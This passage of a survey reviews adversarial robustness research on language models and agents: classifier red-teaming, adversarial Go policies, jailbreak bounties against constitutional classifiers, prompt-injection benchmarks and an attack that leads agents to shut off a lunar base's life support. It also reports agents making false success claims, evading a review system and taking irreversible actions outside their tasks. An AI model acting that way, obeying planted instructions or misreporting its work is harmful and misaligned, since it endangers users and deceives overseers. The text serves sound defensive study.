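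### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research's attempt to block violent text is an early example of this loop. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose a simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier was meant to reject any proposal that added an injury or made an existing one worse. The model kept proposing sentences until the classifier accepted one. The researchers treated any injury that got through as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

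The team used three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, which gave 1,492 training examples. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased these into another 12,514. Contractors then produced 4,904 more by editing injurious passages with software that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

| | Before adversarial training | After training on all three attacks |
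|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of accepted sentences with an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Injurious test passages that the classifier missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a new failure with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the model's sentences contained an injury. Nearly all the improvement on ordinary text therefore came from the original classifier, which the team set strictly enough to reject more than half of proposals. Two misses are far too few to distinguish a rate of 0.003% from one of 0.002%.

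After the training, attackers needed twice as long to find each failure. Redwood Research estimated that the original 13 minutes of a contractor's time cost about $8, so the cost of finding a failure rose to roughly $16. Finding one by checking random sentences would have cost about $10,000. A commenter on the announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Ziegler replied that the team had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that 4,900 software-assisted examples weren't many for a model of that size.

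The retrained classifiers caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions. Attacks on the final version worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so it had few new weaknesses. But in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team concluded that the classifier wasn't really robust. They suspected that much of the gain came from recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples, most of which described injuries only indirectly. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tools and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10% and accepted the passage.

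This doesn't show the loop can't work. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using the same tricks, and the classifier was too small to learn much from the examples. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" and thought other kinds of attack probably still worked.

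### Go programs that lost to weak players

Go is a test case without the weak model or the vague idea of injury that might explain Redwood's result. It is a board game with exact rules in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human and learn by playing against themselves, so they have faced an opponent in every training game.

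In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. An attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for KataGo's likely moves but couldn't inspect the network's internals.

The earliest attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all before moving. The researchers added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the patched program. This one still lost to human amateurs, but it found a more serious weakness in KataGo, which it lured into forming a ring of stones that it could capture whole. Trained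 with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 97% of games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move and played well above human strength.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell just one move before the capture. An agent that asked for help when its confidence was low would have asked far too late. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

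KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own: nine rounds of attack and retraining, and a program built on a different kind of neural network. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each defence.

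| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against premature passing | 96% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different kind of network | 78% | 65,536 |

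All of these attackers captured rings, but they varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it. These variations make little difference to a human, who can learn the general rule from a short explanation. The defended programs seem to have learned something narrower. Another attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

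The retraining did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The 42% in the table came from an attacker trained with 26% of that computing. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could find a large variety of attacks with less computing.

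### Larger models and longer reasoning

Go programs and small classifiers may be poor guides to today's language models, which are much larger and can reason before they answer. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), mostly on classification tasks. Without safety training, larger models didn't reliably resist attacks better. In one model family, attacks on a film-review classifier succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam classification, however, one model did worse than another a fiftieth of its size.

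Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. In training, the hostile text came at the end of the input. When attackers moved it slightly earlier, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones benefited less. No model was reliably protected when attackers put it at the beginning.

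Howe and colleagues also compared how much attackers and defenders gain from more computing. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep a 2% success rate. The defender gained even less from the extra training when the attack was new. If, for illustration, the computing an attacker needs grew with the square root of the defender's, the defender would have to use 100 times as much to make attacks require ten times as much. The defender could still have the advantage, because it trains once, while the attacker in this study needed separate computing for each input. Attacks on larger models also require more computing to begin with, and if that trend continues, defence could eventually require less than attack.

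Larger models take more computing to attack, but how much more depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing an attacker needs to make half of a set of harmful requests succeed. From a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, that amount rose 20-fold for an attack that uses the model's internals to guide a search, but only 2.8-fold for ready-made prompt templates. Much of the 20-fold rise must come from the extra computing needed to run a larger model rather than from greater resistance to attack, because the search runs the target model many times and a model 14 times the size takes about 14 times as much computing to run. The templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten tries.

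Safety training can also protect a model against one attack while making it more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that had received extra safety training. With the extra training, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 75% for an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, but rose from 36% to 67% for the attack that uses the model's internals.

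The evidence on longer reasoning is more encouraging, within limits. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two of OpenAI's reasoning models think for longer, without any adversarial training. The attacks' success rate often fell towards zero, with important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) finds that longer reasoning also helps open models, or at least does no harm, if only the final answer is exposed. If the intermediate steps are exposed too, robustness steadily falls as reasoning gets longer. In Go, more search also helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of its games to the ring attacker when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

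The best evidence of protection beyond the training attacks comes from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), in which an attacking model and a defending model train together. Three established attacks that adapt their prompts to the target succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model and 7% to 25% of the time against the trained defender. Here too, the defence worked best against the kind of attack it mainly targeted, which writes readable prompts.

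Progress isn't steady from one release to the next, either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attack success fell from 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Success with one-shot persuasion, the attack that took the least effort in the study, rose from 0.42% to 7.63% between the two Fable versions. Child-safety failures under a more elaborate attack fell by more than half over the same update, so fixing one category of harm evidently didn't protect against the others.

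### Classifiers under sustained attack

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put a separate classifier around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question, and offered up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

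That classifier also refused many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% with no classifier, and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But those attempts came from an automated test, so the 3,000 hours provide little evidence of how the practical version would fare against determined people.

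Further attacks found weaknesses in the system. It checked requests and answers separately, and attackers could make each look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a classifier that reads each answer together with its request, and then a two-stage version that needs less compute. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions.

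| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | None in the bounty programme |

The rate of discovery roughly halved after the design changed, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 226,000 queries, with about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

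Cunningham and colleagues then added a check on the model's internal activity. Attackers spent 1,700 hours on this final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, this result implies, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one per 570 hours. This estimate is crude and applies only to attackers with similar skills and tools. Still, several hundred hours is far longer than Redwood's 26 minutes. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Two that worked against the older classifiers cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% and 49%.

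### What a higher price buys

These results support two readings. The pessimistic one is that nobody yet knows how to make a learned system robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that no such system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. It puts the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world at 20%, and the chance of never solving it at 35%.

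On the other reading, a defender succeeds by making attacks take more effort than they are worth, and perfect robustness is the wrong goal. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow this idea from computer security, where engineers judge a system by its "work factor", the effort needed to break it. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might even make KataGo take too much effort to exploit.

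The two readings differ less than they seem to. The FAR.AI article treats the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, and it allows for bounded losses and temporary diversions. So the disagreement is mostly about how quickly attacks can be made harder. In cryptography, each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the defender. None of the experiments on learned systems shows a defence that adds nearly as much work for attackers with so little effort.

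How much work a successful attack must take depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose attackers spend 10,000 hours a year on the file-tidying agent and need $h$ hours on average for each success. If successes come at random, the company should expect $10{,}000/h$ of them a year, and its chance of having none is $e^{-10{,}000/h}$. Suppose also that repairing the damage from a recoverable attack costs £5,000.

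| Hours per success | Expected repair bill for the year | Chance of a year with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £50,000 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | £5,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | £500 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | £50 | 99% |

If the company can repair the damage, making attacks ten times harder cuts its bill by 90%, which may be all it needs. Each successful attack also gives it a new training example, so it can continue the training loop with real attacks. But if one successful attack destroys the only copy of the records, the company will still probably lose them within a year, even with the same tenfold improvement. For a 99% chance of keeping them that long, attacks must become 1,000 times harder, and the training example from a successful attack comes too late to help. Ziegler made the same distinction in the AXRP interview, saying that a low rate of recoverable failures might be acceptable, but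 an AI takeover must never happen.

The calculation assumes that attackers keep working as hard when attacks become more expensive. Many would give up, especially those who want money. Someone who wants to ruin the company may not, and one such person can be enough to cause the harm.

Attackers can also use attacks that others have found. Training the ring attacker took over 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but people who read about the attack could then beat several Go programs by hand. The difficulty of finding an attack therefore protects a system only until somebody publishes or sells the attack. If the damage from the first use can be undone, developers may be able to patch the weakness before many others try to exploit it.

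When a single successful attack can do irreversible harm, it makes sense to rely on something other than recognising attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that keeps rewording planted instructions until they get past an agent's defence. If a detector is retrained on the reworded instructions, the attacker can always reword them again. The most robust defences in the benchmark, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the values it passes to its tools. For example, if the agent may take email addresses only from the user, a stranger's support ticket can't supply the address to which it sends customer records, however the ticket is worded.

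## Language-model agents given the same tasks in benign and hostile settings

A language model can become less safe when only its setting changes. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025) tested eight models on 100 harmful requests, first in a chat window and then as agents operating a web browser. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% in the browser, even though the requests were not disguised. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed least, complying with 11% and 10% as browser agents. For most of the models, adding a very long web page or a set of dummy tools to the chat did not reproduce the drop in refusals. The researchers suspect that safety training had included too few examples of agents at work. All eight models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a refusal rate measured in chat is still weak evidence of how a model will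 behave as an agent.

That experiment changed the setting but kept the request hostile, so it could not isolate the effect of an adversary. To measure that effect, researchers have to give the same model the same tools and tasks with and without an attack.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The file-tidying agent could be attacked from three sources. A malicious user might tell it to copy customer records to a private account. A stranger might plant instructions in a support ticket, even if the user is honest. A compromised tool might report that a backup had finished when it hadn't.

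Planted instructions and false tool results allow an exact comparison between benign and hostile settings, because the user's task and its correct result stay the same. Comparisons between honest and malicious users always involve different tasks and different criteria for success, because the malicious user's task is itself harmful and the right response is usually to refuse it.

To compare an agent's behaviour with and without planted instructions, researchers must use the same model settings and number of attempts in both conditions. The agent must also encounter the instructions, since an agent that never opens a ticket that contains them hasn't resisted the attack. Some errors in the attacked runs would have happened anyway, so researchers also need attack-free runs of the same tasks to estimate how many to subtract.

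Write $s_0$ for the share of tasks the agent handles safely without an adversary and $s_1$ for the share it handles safely with one. A simple measure of how much safety carries over is

$$\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

A small gap between benign and hostile results is reassuring only if the benign results are good. Suppose one agent handles 190 of 200 tasks safely without an attack and 152 with one, a ratio of 80%. A second agent handles 80 safely without an attack and 76 with one, a ratio of 95%. The second agent's safety carries over better, but it handles only half as many tasks safely under attack, so anyone choosing between them should prefer the first.

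### Honest users and malicious ones

Language-model agents do poorly on several benchmarks. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 356 tasks involving files, a command line, a browser and simulated colleagues. In some tasks, the user was honest and nobody interfered. In others, the user was malicious, or the user was honest but the agent had to deal with a colleague or customer who had bad intentions.

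With an honest user and no interference, the agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. GPT-4o, for example, wrote a secret access key into a shared codebase because that was the quickest way to finish the job. The researchers built every task to contain an easy but unsafe solution, so these rates don't describe ordinary office work, but they do show that an agent can do a lot of harm without an adversary.

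Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the worst rate with honest users, 85.7%, and one of the best with malicious users, 30%. Its rate was more than twice as high when a malicious colleague approached an honest user's agent as when the user was malicious. This is probably because the model had learned to refuse requests that looked malicious, which helped much less when the danger was in the details of a normal task or came from someone other than the user. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, did much better with honest users and worse with malicious ones.

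The true rates may be higher. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge most of the results, and asked two experts to check 100 of GPT-4o's runs. The experts labelled 90% of the runs they thought had reached the danger as unsafe, against 45% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also judged that 35% to 49% of tasks had broken down before the agent reached the danger. The researchers excluded these tasks from the rates, but a model that becomes better at navigating websites will reach more of the dangers.

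*LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 long tasks with simulated tools. In the benign cases, an honest user's instructions were vague, badly ordered or incomplete. In the adversarial cases, someone split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, invented earlier events, planted instructions in the environment, or tried to override the agent's rules. The table gives the percentage of runs that a model-based judge rated safe throughout. The last column covers only the benign tasks in which the agent had to notice that important details were missing.

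| Model | Benign | Adversarial | Benign, details missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 96% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 82% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 31% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 9% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 6% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| Average of all 13 | 29% | 32% | 7% |

Average safety was similar with and without an adversary, but some of the safest models did better against adversaries than with honest users, while most of the others did worse. Part of this comes from the scoring. An adversarial run counts as safe only if the agent refuses or stops before doing harm, so an agent that refused everything would score 100% on those runs. A benign run counts as safe if the agent finishes the job carefully or stops to ask about an ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was evidently very good at recognising attacks but very bad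 at recognising when it needed to ask a question.

That second weakness matters for the file-tidying agent because its instructions are also vague. Ten of the 13 models had their lowest safe rate on file tasks, although Chen and colleagues caution that these tasks contained a different mix of risks from the others. The automatic judge was more reliable here than in OpenAgentSafety, matching human labels on 202 of the 210 runs where two annotators agreed.

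### The same task with a hazard added

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, come much closer to an exact comparison. They took 618 tasks from a simulated set of nine apps and built several versions of each, all with the same instruction and correct result. One version had no added hazard, others each had one of four hazards, and a final version had every hazard that suited the task. Sixteen models completed about 202,000 runs.

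The hazards were a message from someone other than the user asking for a change to the task, an instruction planted in a record, text that tempted the agent to make changes in an app the task didn't require, and a tool error that didn't show whether an action had gone through. The table shows averages over the models. The rates in the third column come only from runs in which all the hazards were present and the agent read the text.

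| Hazard added | Tasks passed | Agent acted on the text | Runs with an irreversible effect outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – | 1.5% |
| Request from somebody else | 37.7% | 46.2% | 1.9% |
| Planted instruction | 62.8% | 19.5% | 5.9% |
| Temptation to use another app | 53.6% | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| Ambiguous tool error | 56.6% | – | 3.5% |
| All together | 31.3% | – | 20.0% |

The planted instruction reduced task success the least, making a model fail about a tenth of the tasks it had passed without hazards. The request from somebody else made it fail about four-tenths. Such a request may come from someone who is not an attacker, as in one task where the user chooses a new password and a friend emails to suggest a different one. But an attacker could write a similar message just as easily, and agents seem to treat it as legitimate when they would distrust an instruction hidden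 in a record.

The irreversible effects bear more directly on safety. Planted instructions alone made them about four times as common. With all the hazards present, they were 13 times as common as with none, mainly because of the temptation to use another app. If each run were an independent job on a live system, the chance of finishing ten jobs without such an effect would fall from about 86% with no hazards to 11% with all of them. That estimate is pessimistic because it assumes every job contains every hazard. The apps were also simulated, so none of the effects were really permanent.

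The hazards also made problems harder to detect. Agents claimed success on an unfinished task, or claimed an action they had never taken, in 61% of runs with the hazards, up from 27% without them. Such false reports can make damage permanent, since a company can restore a deleted file only if it learns of the deletion before the backup expires.

The tool errors in this experiment weren't malicious, but they give some idea of what a misleading tool could do. In about half of the runs with an ambiguous error, the agent either repeated an action that had already gone through or failed to repeat one that hadn't. About two-fifths of those mistakes had a duplicate effect, such as paying twice. The strongest models mostly avoided these mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra passed almost as many tasks with the error as without it. An attacker who made a tool return convincing false reports would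 be a harder test, because the agent might get another false report when it checked the first.

The low failure rate from planted instructions may partly reflect how often agents missed them, since agents read the planted text in only 56% of the runs that contained it. Planted instructions made agents fail 3.6% of previously passed tasks when they were in an email and 24.3% when they were in a text message, so a benchmark that used only email would have made the same agents look much safer.

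### Attacks that resemble the job

Planted instructions usually have little to do with the user's task. For example, an agent paying a bill might be told to change a password. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks whose goal is closer to the correct result, such as making the right payment on the wrong date. They compared each attacked run with an attack-free run of the same task and excluded errors that appeared in both. They counted an attack as successful if any of three planted instructions worked.

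AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Across seven models, conventional attacks succeeded at 1.5% to 5.9% of the places where the agent read planted text. Attacks aimed at a nearby wrong result succeeded at 7.5% to 32.4%, and attacks aimed at a nearby harmful result at 2.8% to 12.8%. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 2.3% with conventional attacks to 32.4% with attacks aimed at a wrong result, and the rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 1.5% to 7.5%.

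Different scoring may account for some of the gap in these agent tests, because conventional attacks had to change the state of the environment, while most attacks aimed at nearby wrong results only had to produce a particular tool call. Many of the wrong results would also do little harm. But the same pattern appeared on tasks with no tools, including for a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Conventional attacks succeeded against that model on 3.2% of tasks, and attacks aimed at nearby wrong answers on 36.7%. The model had learned to resist the kind of attack used in the usual tests, much as the Go programs learned to defend against particular rings.

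Planted instructions can also outlast the session in which the agent reads them, because many agents keep notes for later sessions or schedule tasks for themselves. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five models saved a planted instruction and then acted on it in later sessions. GPT-5.4 saved the instruction in 4 of 66 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and Qwen3 235B in 52. GPT-5.4 and Claude nearly always acted later on the instructions they had saved, and the rate did not decline steadily over five sessions for any of the five models. An attacker who succeeds once may therefore do repeated harm until somebody finds the saved instruction.

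Warnings in the agent's instructions had mixed effects. A general reminder to distrust saved material reduced successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero, but Claude also did worse on its ordinary tasks. With the same reminder, attacks through Qwen's saved notes succeeded more often. The researchers also told three models that they could inspect and delete suspicious notes, but none of the models deleted anything.

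### Agents with people's lives in their hands

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) tested an agent in a simulation that combined an attacker with the risk of an irreversible harm, the death of people in the agent's care. The agent ran a lunar base's life-support systems in four-hour shifts, with instructions to keep the four crew members alive. From the seventh shift on, a message from the attacker accompanied the accurate readings that the agent had to check. The attacker could not change the readings or touch the equipment, so any harm had to come from the agent's own commands.

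Without an attack, the agents never shut down life support in 38 full-length episodes. One crew member died in one episode because the simulator gives every person a small random chance of dying. Under attack, whether the agents shut down life support depended heavily on the model and on how the agent's instructions described the channel that carried the message. The table gives the number of episodes in which the agent shut down at least one essential life-support unit. It pools two versions of the instructions and several variants of the GPT models.

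| Model | Channel described as the agent's own assignment | Channel described as messages from peers | Channel described as unverified text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | Not tested | Not tested |

Claude Sonnet 5 never shut anything down in 13 attacked episodes, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 shut something down in five of ten. Across the whole study, the entire crew died in 35 episodes.

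Grok 4.7's results isolate the effect of trust most clearly. It read the same messages in the first two columns, but its instructions described the channel differently, and it obeyed every time in the first and never in the second. In the first column, its designers had told it both to keep the crew alive and to accept assignments from this channel. Those instructions conflicted, so obeying the attacker was less strange than it sounds. But a determined attacker would look for such a channel, and obeying the message would kill four people.

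The messages began by giving the agent reasons to think that its duty to the crew no longer applied, and left it to work out what to do. In 70 of the 90 episodes in which an agent shut down life support under the main attack, the agent acted before the messages had named any equipment, so a filter that searched incoming text for dangerous commands would have found nothing to block.

A shutdown did not kill the crew at once, so the agents had time to reverse it. GPT-5.6 agents turned the equipment back on at least once in 39 of 48 episodes with a shutdown, whereas Grok agents did so in 1 of 36. In one set of 17 episodes, GPT-5.6 shut down life support in 16 but had it off at the end in only one, and no crew died out. In another set, with different attack messages and instructions, it usually left life support off, and seven whole crews died. GPT-5.6 restored the equipment more often when carbon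 dioxide was high, which suggests that it was responding to the danger. If the first shutdown had been irreversible, as deleting the only copy of a database is, GPT-5.6 could not have undone it in any of the 16 episodes in the first set.

Habdank also tested whether higher stakes made agents more careful. A second attack used the same kind of argument to get the agent to skip a redundant check, which could harm nobody. If agents gave human life special weight, they should have refused the lethal request more often than the harmless one. No model did so by a statistically significant margin. When GPT-5.6 trusted the channel, it left life support off for at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes, but skipped the check in only 5 of 17.

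This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model valued procedure above life. The agent could see that the harmless request was wrong by comparing it with its own instructions, but it had no direct way to check some of the claims in the lethal one. Habdank had also spent longer refining the lethal messages. The comparison is also uninformative for models that refused both requests every time, including Claude Sonnet 5. Still, the experiment doesn't support the hope that agents that are careless about small matters will become careful when lives are at stake.

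The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is large but hard to interpret, partly because Habdank tested GPT-6 with attacks developed against earlier models and didn't adapt them. Claude's result needs the same caution, since the attacks were refined mainly against Grok. Claude Sonnet 5 also had only thirteen episodes, all clean, and a model with a true failure rate of 10% would match that about 25% of the time ($0.9^{13}$). GPT-6 might also have recognised the test. Grok 4.7 called its surroundings a simulation before the attack in three-quarters of its episodes but still shut down life support, and there is no record of GPT-5.6's reasoning to compare with GPT-6's.

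### Whether the safest models in benign tests are the safest under attack

Across the 13 models in LPS-Bench, benign and adversarial safety scores have a linear correlation of about 0.88. The four small Llama and Qwen models scored badly on both, but leaving them out changes the correlation very little. Someone choosing between these models by benign score alone would usually have picked one that also did well against adversaries.

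The relationship is weaker in the matched tasks. Across the 16 models that Lia and Dipta tested, the share of tasks a model passed without hazards had a correlation of about 0.73 with the share it passed with all the hazards present. Among the eight strongest models, the correlation was only about 0.35. Testing without hazards therefore separated strong models from weak ones, but it was a poor guide to which strong models would do well with hazards. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra all passed 91% to 93% of tasks without hazards, but they passed 30%, 28% and 73%, respectively, with all the hazards present.

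Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lost the most, which is true in percentage points. The five models with the best clean scores fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, a drop of 47 points, while the five with the worst fell by 24 points. But the two groups kept nearly equal proportions of their clean scores, about 50% for the strongest and 44% for the weakest. How much a planted instruction lowered scores showed no clear trend with capability.

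The two benchmarks make different comparisons. LPS-Bench compares one kind of caution with another, and a developer who trains a model for one has probably also worked on the other. Lia and Dipta's clean score measures whether the agent can do the job, which may have little to do with resisting manipulation. Claude Sonnet 3.7's results in OpenAgentSafety show that a model can have even one kind of caution without having another to the same degree. A correlation across models also doesn't show that any one model's safety carries over, because the correlation would be perfect even if every model lost exactly half of its safety under attack.

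According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI ran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulated deployment, where GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious signs of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never tried to get around the system that reviewed its actions, whereas Sol did in 5% of cases. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely when working as an agent. So behaviour improved from Sol to Astra both with and without an adversary, which agrees with the results from Habdank and from Lia and Dipta. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

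Within one generation, the ranking is less consistent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by users, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material it read. Its siblings Terra and Luna failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of hidden attacks. Sol was the most capable of the three on Lia and Dipta's clean tasks and slightly the most vulnerable to hidden attacks in OpenAI's test, but Terra lost the most in Lia and Dipta's own test of planted instructions. OpenAI's figures are all rates per attempt, so an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed at least once.

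Claude models show similarly mixed results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was safer as an agent than Sonnet 4.6, especially against prompt injection. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark but scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic found that its successor, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious agent tasks about as often as other recent Claude models but gave undesirable answers to single harmful chat requests somewhat more often. Kumar and colleagues found models that were safer in chat than as agents, whereas here the chat results got somewhat worse while the agent results held steady, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

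### Taking the decision away from the model

All these results depend on what the model decides after reading something hostile. A system designer can instead arrange things so that hostile text has no way to trigger an action, whatever the model makes of it. CaMeL, one of the most robust defences in AutoDojo, is the best-known design of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Gong and colleagues describe it, CaMeL separates trusted control flow from untrusted data and restricts where information may go. It works roughly like this:

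1. One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts whatever values the program needs, such as a date or a name. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks every tool call against fixed rules before allowing it.

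Suppose the user asks the file-tidying agent to archive last year's support tickets. A planted instruction in one of the tickets can't add a step that deletes the invoices, because the program was complete before any model read the ticket. As with the restriction on email addresses, the wording of the attack makes no difference. But the protection depends on the software having no relevant bugs and on somebody having written suitable rules.

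CaMeL's design makes the agent less flexible. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest, but AgentDojo's tasks suit the design fairly well. If the user says "do whatever this ticket asks", the agent can't plan its actions before reading the ticket, and a strict system has to refuse or ask the user to approve each step.

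CaMeL also doesn't prevent several of the failures in this section. It is designed for a trusted user, so only its fixed rules protect against a malicious user. If an honest user gives vague instructions, the first model can write a harmful program even without an attacker. CaMeL keeps untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes, but that text can still be false. If the user asks the agent to pay the amount on an invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses the amount. Attacks that aim for a slightly wrong result are well suited to exploiting this, although a cap on payments could limit the damage.

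The lunar base also raises the problem of deciding what counts as trusted. If its designers had let the compromised channel supply the agent's instructions, a system like CaMeL would have treated the attacker's message as a legitimate request. Habdank therefore argues that designers should decide outside the model which channels may change a standing duty, and that retrieved text should never be able to change a duty if breaking it does irreversible harm. For example, the base's equipment could ignore any command from the agent to cut off the crew's oxygen, and the file-tidying agent could use an account without permission to delete the only copy of anything. Either restriction would hold even if the attacker had completely persuaded the model, but a person would have to be available for the rare case in which the shutdown or deletion was right.

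## Permanent damage by language-model agents when nobody is attacking

Preventing an agent's account from deleting the only copy of anything also protects a company when nobody has tampered with the agent. During 2026, several developers reported that coding agents had erased their files or databases during ordinary work, with no sign of a malicious user or planted instructions. The environments were benign, but the errors were serious because they were hard to reverse.

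### A test of whether agents overwrite people's work

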